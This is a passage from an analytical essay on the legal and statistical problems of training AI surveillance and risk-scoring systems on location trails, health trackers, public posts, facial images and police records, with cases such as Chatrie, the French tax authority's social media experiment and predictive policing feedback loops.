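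Unlike in *Carpenter*, where the suspect was known, police in *Chatrie* had only a place and a time. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019, apparently while talking on a phone. Police got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose the phones that were inside a boundary at a given time. The boundary was a circle with a radius of 150 metres that also included a church.

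Google gave the police nameless records for 19 users who had been inside the circle within half an hour of the robbery. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of those users' movements, this time including movements outside the circle. These records showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. The police then asked for three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that this was a search too. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her opinion that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that police with access to everyone's past movements can choose which hours to look at. She was responding to the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal little. The government also argued that users had volunteered their data by switching on Location History. The Court pointed out that Google had repeatedly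 prompted people to do so, and had warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" otherwise.

The Court didn't decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the appeals court to determine whether the warrant was specific enough and had adequate grounds at each step. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, Chatrie will probably gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Google has moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but many other apps, including Starbucks according to the article, keep location records on company servers. The article also suggests that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for all digital records, so the reasoning in *Kurtz* may not last.

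Neither case was about training. Still, a warrant requires probable cause and must specify what the police may search. An agency that wanted millions of location trails to train a model would have no crime scene or hour to name, so it is hard to see how it could get a valid warrant. The agency could still ask for counts, or buy trails from a broker, which raises separate legal questions.

The phone companies AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint also sold customers' locations to intermediaries, which resold them to other businesses. In an early scandal over this trade, *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that a Missouri sheriff had been charged with using one of the resulting services to track phones without court orders, and that his alleged targets included a judge and state police officers.

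The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, fined the four carriers a total of about $196 million in 2024. The carriers argued that the FCC's procedure denied them a jury trial, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument by eight votes to one on 4 June 2026. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the fines survived because a company can refuse to pay and owes nothing until the government wins a jury trial. The decision has little bearing on location privacy, and it may encourage the next carrier to wait and see whether the government sues.

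### Pulse, sleep and periods

Köbis and colleagues expected anti-corruption systems to draw on self-tracking devices. A fitness tracker shines light into the wrist to measure the pulse and uses a motion sensor to count steps and estimate sleep. Period-tracking apps mostly rely on what users enter, such as the dates of their periods, their symptoms and when they had sex.

Self-tracking records can reveal a good deal about health. Tejaswini Mishra and colleagues, in *Pre-symptomatic detection of COVID-19 from smartwatch data* (2020), examined the records of 32 people who had caught the virus and found changes in heart rate, steps or sleep in 26 of them. Where the researchers knew when symptoms began, the changes had usually appeared by then. Alcohol and pregnancy also raise the resting heart rate, and a late period in the records may be the first sign of a pregnancy the user hasn't told anyone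 about.

Self-tracking records reveal much less about wrongdoing than location records do. An official's pulse might rise when she takes a bribe, but it would also rise when she climbs stairs, drinks coffee or refuses a bribe. To train a model to tell these apart, a developer would need heart-rate records from moments when people took bribes, and nobody has such records.

In criminal cases, body data have mostly helped to check one person's story. Richard Dabate of Connecticut told police that an intruder had shot his wife, but her Fitbit had recorded her moving for nearly an hour after the time he gave. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022. In Ohio, Ross Compton said he woke to find his house on fire, packed bags and threw them out of a window. Police obtained the data from his pacemaker, and a cardiologist thought it highly improbable that a man in his condition could have done that.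 Prosecutors charged him with arson, but he died before trial. The Ohio case is more troubling because a pacemaker, unlike a Fitbit, cannot be taken off.

Menstrual data became a legal concern in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and many states banned it. A missed period followed by a normal cycle could suggest an abortion, but a miscarriage, stress or forgetting to open the app could equally produce the same record. Virginia responded in 2024 by prohibiting search warrants for menstrual data on electronic devices. The law is unusually strict because it protects the data even when police have a named suspect and good grounds for a search.

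Most American disputes have instead been about companies. The FTC alleged that Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, had promised to keep users' health data private but shared it with Facebook, Google and other firms. Flo settled in 2021 and agreed to get users' consent before sharing their health data. In a separate class action, Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million. Meta, Facebook's owner, went to trial, and in August 2025 a jury found that it had broken California's eavesdropping law. Software inside the app had sent Meta reports of events such as a user entering her period dates, and users had no practical way of seeing this.

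Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) deals with the problem more directly. Companies need consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell them. The act covers vital signs, reproductive health, health information that an algorithm has inferred from other data, and precise locations that suggest someone sought treatment. It also bans geofences around clinics for tracking patients or sending them advertisements. But it leaves two large gaps for monitoring systems, because it doesn't apply to government agencies or contractors handling data for them, and it doesn't protect people acting as employees. A police force could therefore use wristbands to track its officers' health without breaching the act.

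Researchers have already put heart monitors on police officers for benign reasons. Simon Baldwin and colleagues, in *Stress-Activity Mapping* (2019), recorded the heart rates of 64 Canadian officers on ordinary duty, and had to allow for physical movement to isolate stress. Judith Andersen and colleagues, in *Reducing Lethal Force Errors by Modulating Police Physiology* (2018), taught 57 officers to control their bodies' reactions in stressful scenarios. Afterwards, the officers made better decisions about when to shoot, although the study had no separate control group.

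This kind of training could save lives, but only if officers are willing to wear the monitors. If a system also used the readings to score officers' risk of misconduct, an officer with an anxious temperament or a heart condition might get a worse score than a calm officer who bullies people. Officers who expected this would not wear the monitors. European law already bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their bodies.

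### Movements compared with bodies

Fitness apps collect both location and self-tracking records, and they can expose officials who have never used one. In October 2024 *Le Monde* reported that it had identified 26 American, 12 French and six Russian presidential bodyguards through their public profiles on Strava, an app for sharing runs and bicycle rides. One of the Americans had gone jogging from a San Francisco hotel a few hours before President Joe Biden arrived there for his 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping. The profiles of Emmanuel Macron's guards revealed a private weekend in Normandy that wasn't on his official agenda.

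A journalist could use location trails like these to check whether a minister attended the conference he claimed expenses for, but an assassin could also use them to learn which hotel to watch. Deleting the president's own data would prevent neither use, because his guards had carried the devices. The trails were dangerous largely because they were recent and precise. A rule that allowed only old records, showing no more than the district and the day, would remove most of the danger and keep much of their value for checking expenses.

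The main argument for restricting location records is that they reveal people's associations, such as whom they meet, where they pray and which lawyer they consult. A government can use that knowledge to break up an opposition party or find a newspaper's source. But movements are also conduct, and sometimes the conduct in question, as when an inspector signs off a building he never visited. The public has an interest in knowing where officials go on duty, which is why Chen and colleagues' study has value. An outright ban would lose that value, whereas a ban on training with identifiable trails of the general public would still allow aggregate counts and warrants against particular suspects.

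Body data need stricter treatment for a different reason: people have less control over them. A person can leave her phone at home for an evening, though that may look suspicious too, but she can't decide not to have a fever, an irregular heartbeat or a miscarriage. These are also states rather than acts, so even a perfectly accurate reading doesn't show that she did anything wrong. She also can't freely take off a wristband that her employer requires her to wear. Excluding body data from training would probably do little to weaken a system that looks for corruption or abuse of power. It wouldn't affect cases like Dabate's, because detectives there needed one woman's step count, not a model trained on everyone's.

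## Are public social media posts fair to use?

People choose what to post, and most platforms let them choose who can read it, so many people think that anyone who posts publicly can no longer object to who reads it. If a plumber advertises weekend jobs on an open page, her neighbours can see the advert, and it would be odd to forbid a tax inspector from looking at it.

One reply, based on contextual integrity, is that the plumber expected customers, and perhaps a nosy neighbour, to read a few posts and mostly forget them. She didn't expect a permanent system to copy everything she wrote, join it to her tax returns and adjust her score. Courts have accepted versions of this reply. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the US Supreme Court found that people keep a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even if each entry is already public in some courthouse. The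 European Court of Human Rights held in *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) that public information can fall within someone's private life once the state systematically collects and stores it.

But people's expectations alone can't determine whether their public posts are fair to use. A minister who posts pictures from a contractor's yacht probably didn't expect an auditor to see them either, yet the pictures could be evidence of a conflict of interest.

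Whether public posts are fair to use depends largely on what an agency does with them. An inspector who reads one account usually has a reason to pick that person, and can stop if she finds nothing. An agency that collects posts in bulk copies everyone's before it has a reason to look at anyone, and it still has the copies if people delete the originals. If it trains a classifier on those posts, it also uses people whom nobody suspects as examples of innocence, and it can then run the classifier on people whose posts weren't in the original collection.

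### The French tax experiment

France has tried to regulate these steps separately. Its tax authority, the DGFiP, began running a data-mining system called CFVR in 2013. According to a committee opinion of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, CFVR used the authority's own files, other agencies' files and outside sources such as paid databases. Article 154 of the 2020 budget law, passed in December 2019, let the tax and customs authorities add public posts in a three-year experiment.

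The data protection regulator, CNIL, had warned that collecting data on everyone first could have a "substantial impact" on privacy and free expression online. *Amendement n° II-1507*, by Roussel, Dufrègne and colleagues, cited that warning in seeking to delete the article, but the chamber rejected the amendment. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee, a speaker objected that the article treated several million users as potential fraudsters, and asked whether the authorities needed it, given that existing data mining had helped recover €640 million in nine months.

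The Constitutional Council upheld most of the article but struck down the part that would have covered people who ignored a formal demand to file a return (Conseil constitutionnel, *Commentaire Décision n° 2019-796 DC du 27 décembre 2019*, 2019). The authority already knew who these people were, so it did not need to search the internet for them.

The Council also set two conditions. The content had to be freely accessible, which excluded anything behind a password or a registration page. Users had to have clearly made it public themselves, so the authorities could use only what people had deliberately disclosed about themselves. They could not, for example, use a photograph of someone at a villa if a friend had posted it.

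The ministry and the regulator then disagreed about what "deliberately" meant. The ministry thought that users who left their pages open had disclosed what was on them. In CNIL's *Délibération no 2020-124 du 10 décembre 2020* (2021), the regulator replied that disclosure requires a voluntary act, and failing to change a privacy setting isn't one. It also asked the ministry not to collect other people's comments. According to the official guidance on Service-Public.fr, the authorities may not use comments on someone's page.

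The decree of February 2021 divided the experiment into a learning phase and an operating phase. In the learning phase, the authorities could collect posts to build their tools and find indicators of fraud, such as keywords, but could not target anyone. Algorithms generated candidate indicators, and staff removed any that would require sensitive data. In the operating phase, the authorities could use the indicators to look for undeclared businesses, people who falsely claimed to live abroad, and certain customs offences. CFVR received only a table showing which accounts matched which indicators, and the authorities could not base automated decisions on it.

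The ministry wanted the EU's rules on police data to govern both phases. CNIL argued that the learning phase wasn't yet a search for offenders and so fell under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The ministry agreed to change the decree.

The tax authority planned to learn from only about 100 businesses and about ten people suspected of claiming a false foreign address. Ten people are far too few to train a text classifier from scratch, so the result was probably closer to a checklist than to a model of how fraudsters write. Customs would collect only from pages related to tobacco. France therefore restricted training more tightly than operation, where the large-scale collection takes place. Because the indicators didn't exist yet, the decree couldn't specify what the operating phase would collect. CNIL saw this as a weakness and asked for a separate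 regulation for that phase.

Parliament extended the scheme at the end of 2023. Petit, Pic and colleagues had proposed giving CNIL two months to make recommendations before each collection could start. Cazeneuve, in *Amendement n° 456*, instead proposed deleting a clause that let CNIL make recommendations, arguing that CNIL already had several chances to intervene.

The tax authority's current rules are looser than the original ones. According to the DGFiP's *Document de présentation du traitement de données à caractère personnel*, the authority now also looks for businesses that understate their income, and it collects public content even where it must open an account to see it. The Council's 2019 condition had excluded such content. The authority still may not use photographs in which someone else has tagged a person, or collect from dating and health apps. It deletes learning data within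 30 days, and sensitive data within five days. Once the system is in operation, the authority can keep useful findings for a year, or until any proceedings end. People can ask to see and correct their data, but they can't object to the collection and have no right to be told about it.

The law required an interim and a final evaluation, but it is hard to tell whether the posts have helped because the published revenue figures cover data mining as a whole, most of which doesn't depend on posts. A 2024 report for the Assemblée nationale found that data mining selected about 56% of the business audits covered by the government's target in 2023, but that all audits chosen this way produced only €2.07 billion of the €15.2 billion in tax and penalties that the authority demanded. It added that nobody had worked out how much the authority would have found without the technology. The ministry's *Bilan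 du contrôle fiscal 2025* (2026) credits data mining with recovering €2.8 billion in 2025, but it also gives no separate figure for posts.

### Posts at the American border

The United States has gone much further with foreigners. Since 2019 the State Department has asked nearly all visa applicants for their social media usernames from the past five years, a rule it expected to affect about 14.7 million people a year. In March 2025 Axios reported that the department would use AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other terrorist groups, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The following month, US Citizenship and Immigration Services said it would count antisemitic activity on social media against people applying for immigration benefits.

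In June 2025 the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make all their profiles public. In December it extended the instruction to skilled workers on H-1B visas. Customs and Border Protection proposed requiring usernames from visitors who don't need a visa.

The government argues that every visa decision is a national security decision and that a visa is a privilege, not a right. A state does have wide discretion over whom it admits, and a consular officer who finds an applicant praising a massacre has learned something relevant. But the "already public" argument doesn't work for posts that became public only because the government told their author to unlock them. Under CNIL's test, someone who unlocks a profile to get a visa has hardly chosen to disclose its contents.

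American courts have so far dealt mainly with punishments for speech. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, two academic associations challenged the arrest and deportation of noncitizen students and scholars over pro-Palestinian speech. An official testified that his analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, drawn largely from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel. On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The remedy he ordered in January 2026 covered only members of the two associations. In October 2025, three trade unions filed a separate suit challenging the monitoring itself.

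The evidence that screening finds dangerous people is poor. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2017 that the department's pilot schemes lacked criteria for judging whether they worked. In 2021 the White House budget office rejected an earlier plan to collect travellers' usernames because the department hadn't shown that they would be useful. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 on documents in which intelligence officials concluded that visa applicants' usernames added no value to screening for terrorism.

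In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement tried to go beyond screening and sought software to predict which visitors would commit crimes and which would contribute to society. Fifty-four computer scientists and other experts wrote that no method could do this reliably, and the agency dropped the machine-learning requirement in 2018. Today's language models handle slang, irony and foreign languages far better than the software of 2017, so some of the old objections have weakened. But developers still lack the labeled data to train a model to make these predictions. Hardly any visa holders commit terrorist attacks, so a model would have very few examples to learn from, and "contributes to society" has no agreed definition.

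A developer could ask people to label posts as threatening or hateful instead, but the model then learns the labellers' misunderstandings. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to classify African Americans' tweets as offensive, compared with other people's tweets.

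Some evidence also suggests that people post less when they expect the government to read what they write. Noncitizen academics testified in *AAUP v. Rubio* that they had held back from writing and protesting. In a survey cited in the unions' complaint, most United Auto Workers members who knew of the monitoring said they had changed what they did on social media. The exact share deserves little weight because the survey came from a party to the lawsuit and relied on self-reports. *Under Surveillance* (2016), an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, found a similar effect. Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government monitors online activity, and those who thought the monitoring justified became less willing to voice opinions on Facebook that they believed were in the minority. If supporters of monitoring also hold back, an agency can't assume that only people with something to hide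 will stop posting.

### What the platforms forbid

Most platform rules against surveillance date from the Geofeedia affair. Geofeedia, a Chicago company, collected public posts by location and sold access to police. In October 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union published records showing that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had supplied Geofeedia with data, and that the company had advertised its product as a way to monitor protests. According to Geofeedia's marketing, police in Baltimore County ran photographs from social media through facial recognition during the 2015 protests over Freddie Gray's death in custody, and arrested people with outstanding warrants directly from the crowd.

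The three platforms cut off Geofeedia's access to their data. In 2017 Facebook and Instagram explicitly barred developers from using their data to build surveillance tools, and Twitter tightened its enforcement of a similar rule. These bans matter because official data feeds are the easiest way to collect posts in bulk, and a platform can close a developer's feed without going to court.

Platforms' bans on using their data for surveillance have large gaps. Dataminr, a company with privileged access to Twitter's data, alerted police to protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, and Twitter accepted its account that this was news alerting rather than surveillance. Other companies don't use the official feeds. Meta sued Voyager Labs in 2023, alleging that the company had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to copy data from over 600,000 Facebook users. When Meta sued Bright Data, a federal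 judge ruled in January 2024 that Meta's terms did not bar the company from collecting public data while logged out. The bans therefore work better against developers who have signed a contract than against scrapers who never log in.

Platform rules can also protect officials who should be open to scrutiny. Politwoops, a civic project, published tweets that politicians had deleted. Twitter cut off the American version's access in 2015, arguing that a member of Congress should be as free to delete a tweet as anyone else, and restored it only at the end of the year. A ban based on what a tool does with posts, regardless of who wrote them, will also block citizens who monitor their representatives.

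### Faces

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Its software converts each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect and gets the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. Twitter, Google and Facebook demanded in 2020 that Clearview stop copying their users' pictures, but it kept its database and went on adding to it.

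A facial recognition match can be wrong. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana after a Clearview search identified him as a suspect. He said he had never been to Louisiana, and he spent nearly a week in jail.

Clearview has defended itself with the "already public" argument. Canada's privacy commissioners rejected it in 2021, finding that people who post a picture don't thereby agree to its use for identifying them to the police. An Alberta judge accepted in 2025 that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, but also found the province's consent rule too broad, because it would catch ordinary search engines as well. That seems a sensible distinction. A search engine also copies public pages in bulk, but it doesn't turn every holiday photograph into a means of identifying a stranger. (EU law now bans the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition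 databases, and activists have used similar software to identify police officers.)

Correct matches can also do harm. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and arrested him, and he was fined. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that using facial recognition to identify and arrest him violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin hadn't posted those pictures, so the French rule on deliberate disclosure would have kept them out of a tax investigation.

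Predicting corruption from a face differs from recognising a face because the software has to judge the person's character. Köbis and colleagues wrote that such models already exist, but their examples only weakly support this. One came from *White Collar Crime Risk Zones*, a 2017 project by Brian Clifton, Sam Lavigne and Francis Tseng that satirised predictive policing. Its creators averaged the LinkedIn photographs of 7,000 finance executives to produce the face of a typical white-collar criminal, and promised real-time facial analysis later.

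The other example was serious but wasn't about corruption. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained models on photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals, and reported nearly 90% accuracy. The criminals' photos came from the police, and 330 of them showed wanted suspects rather than convicts. The other photos came from the internet. Critics noticed that the supposed non-criminals tended to wear white collars and smile slightly, so the models may have learned to distinguish police photos from the kind men post on their employers' websites.

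Köbis and colleagues also cited a psychological study by Chujun Lin, Ralph Adolphs and Michael Alvarez (2018), in which people shown photographs of unfamiliar American politicians picked out those convicted of corruption somewhat better than chance. Lin and colleagues suggested that people may offer more bribes to politicians who look corruptible, or that investigators and juries may treat these politicians more harshly, so the result doesn't mean that corruption shows in the face.

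The second possibility would make a model trained on convictions invalid. Leaving aside wrongful convictions, for officials with a given kind of face,

share convicted = share who are corrupt × share of the corrupt who get convicted

Suppose 5% of officials are corrupt whatever they look like, but the authorities convict 30% of the corrupt ones who look shifty and only 10% of the rest. Then 1.5% of shifty-looking officials have a conviction, against 0.5% of the others. A model trained on those labels would rate the shifty-looking ones three times as risky, although they are no more corrupt. More photographs would only reinforce this error. If investigators then used the model's scores to choose their next targets, the authorities would convict even more shifty-looking officials, which would appear to confirm the model.

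Auditing officials at random would remove some of this bias, because their looks would no longer affect who was audited. But any remaining pattern could still reflect age, sex, ethnicity or type of job, none of which shows that a particular official took a bribe.

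## What do records of police encounters teach a model?

Police forces keep records of most of the many official decisions that come before a conviction. Officers who stop somebody usually note the time, the place, their reason and the person's apparent ethnicity. They also log searches, arrests and uses of force. Many police forces keep intelligence files, such as lists of suspected gang members. If someone complains about an officer, the force or an oversight body opens a file on the complaint. Body cameras film encounters from the officer's chest, and people film officers with their phones.

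Most of these records measure police activity as well as crime. An arrest for drug possession requires a person carrying drugs, but also an officer who decides to search him. For offences that nobody reports,

recorded crimes = crimes committed × share that officers discover

and the share discovered depends on where officers go and whom they search. Burglary records depend less on patrols, because the victim usually calls the police. Gang lists can be further from crime than arrests are. Amnesty International UK, which published a report called *Automated Racism* in 2025, found that Greater Manchester Police's gang profiling relied on suspicion or even "perception", without objective evidence of offending. Complaints against officers depend on whether people think that complaining is worth the trouble.

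### Patrols that follow the records

Imagine two districts, East and West, with the same amount of crime. The police have recorded 12 incidents in East and 8 in West, perhaps because of an old crackdown. They divide their next 100 patrols in the same proportion, and one patrol in ten comes across a crime. The 60 patrols in East find six crimes and the 40 in West find four. The totals are now 18 and 12, so East still has 60% of the recorded crime and gets 60% of the next patrols. This could go on for years, and the growing records would seem to confirm that East has 50% more crime than West.

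Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what happens when chance plays a part. In their model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district it stands for and put it back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols going to East eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a distribution that depends only on the starting records:

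long-run share of patrols in East ~ Beta(12, 8)

The average of this distribution is 60%, but there is about an 18% chance that West ends up with more patrols. The true crime rate affects how quickly the share settles, but not the level it settles at.

A small difference in crime makes the result more extreme. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in East and an 11% chance in West, West eventually gets every patrol, although it has only about 52% of the crime. Each visit to West adds slightly more to the records than a visit to East, and those records then lead to more visits.

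Residents' reports weaken this effect, because people can report crimes where no officer is patrolling. If reports and discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives West about 54% of patrols instead of all of them. That is close to the right share, but the calculation assumes victims in both districts are equally willing to call the police. The error grows when crime rates differ more. For two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 drug offences a day, the busier area should get 61% of patrols but would get about 66%.

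Ensign and colleagues also found that discarding more of the incidents officers discover in heavily patrolled places can correct the records. In the example with equal crime, the police would keep 40% of the six incidents from East and 60% of the four from West, which leaves an average of 2.4 for each. But this works only if officers in both districts find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search every teenager in East and hardly anyone in West, the corrected records will still be wrong. The police also need to know where their patrols went, which few American departments record in detail.

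Kristian Lum and William Isaac used real police records to demonstrate the problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They took the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for more crime nearby. They ran it on Oakland's drug crime records from 2010 and compared its targets with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The police had recorded drug crime mostly in a few neighbourhoods, but drug use was estimated to be spread across much of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated rates of drug use were similar.

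One objection is that people may not buy or sell drugs where they live. HRDAG, the researchers' organisation, replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely to happen near home. It added that the feedback effect doesn't depend on these estimates. If police find extra crime wherever the algorithm sends them, it will send them there more often, whatever the true pattern of crime is.

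A more serious limitation is that nobody policed Oakland this way. The Markup (2021) noted that the study did not use actual predictions. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018) studied a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where officers patrolled areas chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had helped found PredPol, but the result is useful evidence against the view that software must make policing more biased. The result doesn't show that the policing was fair, because the human analysts also used police records.

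### When the police broke the law

Even honest officers would produce the feedback loop. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) looks at records that police created during periods of unlawful or racially biased policing. Such "dirty data" can include arrests based on planted evidence and crime figures that a department has manipulated to look better. The paper identifies 13 American jurisdictions that developed or used predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for such practices, and examines Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County, Arizona, in detail.

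The researchers could show that unlawful policing and predictive systems overlapped, but they couldn't trace a particular illegal stop to a particular forecast because departments disclosed too little. Illegal stops could still plausibly affect forecasts, because court remedies seldom change what is in the police database. A judge can stop prosecutors from using drugs found in an illegal search, but the arrest may stay on file and be used to train a model for years.

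Deleting every record from an unlawful period to protect people from prediction would also delete evidence against the police. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that New York City's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, and researchers have since used the records of those stops to measure racial bias.

Amnesty found that at least 33 police forces in Britain had used predictive tools, with 32 using tools that assess places and 11 using tools that assess people. In the year to March 2023, police carried out 24.5 stops and searches for every 1,000 Black people and 5.9 for every 1,000 white people. A model that treated each stop as a warning sign would therefore count about four times as many warning signs per head for Black people as for white people, even though 69% of that year's stops led to no further action. Amnesty also criticised an Essex Police model for using data about people's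 associates, mental health and drug use.

West Midlands Police has admitted that its crime-mapping tools are wrong 80% of the time, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. That figure doesn't by itself show that the tools are bad, because even a good tool for predicting rare crimes in small areas might be wrong most of the time, and a patrol that prevents a stabbing makes the forecast look mistaken. What officers do when they arrive matters more. A wrong forecast does little harm if they walk around and talk to people, but it does a good deal of harm to young men if officers search them, and those searches go into the next round of data.

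The National Police Chiefs' Council told Computer Weekly that the public would expect forces to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and that patrolling hotspots deters violence. It also acknowledged that stop and search can do harm, particularly to Black people. The evidence supports hotspot patrols. Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 78 tests of them, of which 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. But a force can find hotspots by mapping victims' reports, so this evidence doesn't justify training models on stops or gang lists.

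Using victims' reports as labels is probably the best available reform because it removes the most direct way for patrols to shape the data, but it is still imperfect. Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) simulated a system for Bogotá that learned only from victims' reports. The system missed some real hotspots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes. People who distrust the police may therefore get less protection, while people in over-patrolled districts get too many searches.

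Police forces seem likely to use more of these tools. *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing'* (McCaffrey, 2026) reported that the head of Britain's College of Policing named predictive analytics as one of three major uses for AI. A new national centre will keep a registry of the AI that forces use, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. The registry would meet part of Amnesty's demand for openness, although Amnesty wants to ban predictive policing altogether.

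### Predicting who will kill

The Homicide Prediction Project, which the British prime minister's office commissioned, raised the question of whose records should train a model. In a reply to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Justice (2023) said the project was researching whether newer methods and local police data could improve its existing predictions of serious reoffending. Everyone in the study had at least one conviction from before 2015. The ministry said it had acquired police data only about those people and would not use the assessments on individuals.

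Statewatch, the civil liberties group that obtained the project's documents, gave a different account in *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*. It said Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. The data also included "health markers" for addiction, self-harm and disability, among others, which the ministry expected to have "significant predictive power". Officials strongly denied using data about anyone without a conviction, according to a *Guardian* report carried by Magzter.

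These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the same person can be an offender and a victim. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* notes that the data-sharing agreement listed the age at which a person first appeared as a victim. A man convicted of theft at 20 might have reported a beating at 14, and the ministry could use that report without including anyone who had never offended. This overlap would not explain the witnesses and missing people if the police did share separate files on them.

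Even on the ministry's account, a model could treat a child's call for help as a reason to suspect the same person as an adult. Being a victim of violence may well predict later violence, and so may some health markers, so including both would probably make the model more accurate. The argument for excluding them is that people need to be able to report an assault or tell an officer that they feel suicidal without worrying about a future risk score. If people stop, the police lose information that they need much more than a slightly better forecast.

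In its *Full Risk Assessment*, the Ministry of Justice promised to delete the police data and anything derived from them when the project finished. It didn't specify whether that included the weights of a trained model. It rated the risk of the project expanding beyond its purpose as very low, but Statewatch found that other project documents referred to "future operationalisation". In October 2024 the Ministry of Justice (2024) said, in response to another request, that it had carried out no internal reviews of the project.

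The Ministry of Justice already uses a system that predicts reoffending. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* counted 9,420 assessments in one week, and reported that prisoners had been unable to challenge false entries in their records. A false entry can raise a prisoner's own score and also teach the model a wrong pattern that affects other people's scores.

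### Scoring the police

The same kinds of records can help predict which officers will mistreat people. Many American departments have "early intervention" systems that flag an officer who, for example, uses force a certain number of times within six months. The purpose is usually to offer training or counselling before something worse happens.

Samuel Carton and colleagues (2016) built a machine-learning version with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina. They used internal affairs files, arrests, traffic stops, dispatches, training records and information about neighbourhoods, as well as staff data that raises separate questions about officers' privacy. They trained it to predict "adverse events", such as an unjustified use of force or a complaint that investigators upheld. Compared with the department's existing system, it correctly flagged about 12% more officers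 and wrongly flagged about 32% fewer. If the old system had produced 100 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, the new one would produce 112 and 340, so the share of correct flags would rise from 17% to 25%. Most flagged officers in this example would still have no adverse event.

The label has the same weakness as MARA's expulsions in Brazil, because the department decides which complaints to uphold. If investigators routinely believe officers over teenagers, a model will learn to rate officers who mistreat teenagers as low risk.

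An officer who works busy night shifts may attract more complaints simply because she meets more people. Greg Stoddard, Dylan Fitzpatrick and Jens Ludwig (2024) examined this and related problems using records from Chicago. They found that misconduct was partly predictable and that the risk scores did not merely reflect how active an officer was or errors in how the department measured misconduct. Officers at high risk of misconduct on duty often had a higher risk of trouble off duty too. A simple count of past complaints predicted less accurately than machine learning, but the researchers estimated that a prevention programme based on the count could still save more public money than it cost.

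Lawsuits offer a label that the department doesn't control. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach (2019) compared more than 50,000 civilian allegations in Chicago with later civil rights cases. The 1% of officers with the worst allegation records generated almost five times as many payouts as the average officer. This is good evidence that allegations are informative even when investigators don't uphold them. Lawsuits have their own bias, because some victims can't find a lawyer.

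However, prediction may not prevent much misconduct. Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan (2021) estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of Chicago's officers with average ones would have reduced uses of force by only about 6% over ten years. Many incidents involve officers with unremarkable records, so a department also needs better rules and supervision for everyone.

These models need complaint records that go back far enough to show patterns that no single complaint could reveal. Chicago's police union tried to enforce a contract clause that required the city to destroy old disciplinary records, but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against it in 2020. The union's concern was partly reasonable, since a false complaint shouldn't follow an officer for her whole career. But destroying the files would also have hidden those patterns. A department could keep old complaints for research while barring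 managers from using them to discipline or promote anyone.

### What body cameras capture

Complaint files cover only encounters that led someone to complain, but body cameras also film ordinary ones. Rob Voigt and colleagues (2017) studied footage of 981 traffic stops in Oakland. People who weren't told the driver's race read transcripts of a sample of officers' remarks and rated how respectful they were. The researchers then trained a model on the ratings and applied it to more than 36,000 remarks. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear one of the most respectful remarks, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one of the least respectful. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, the location and the outcome of the stop.

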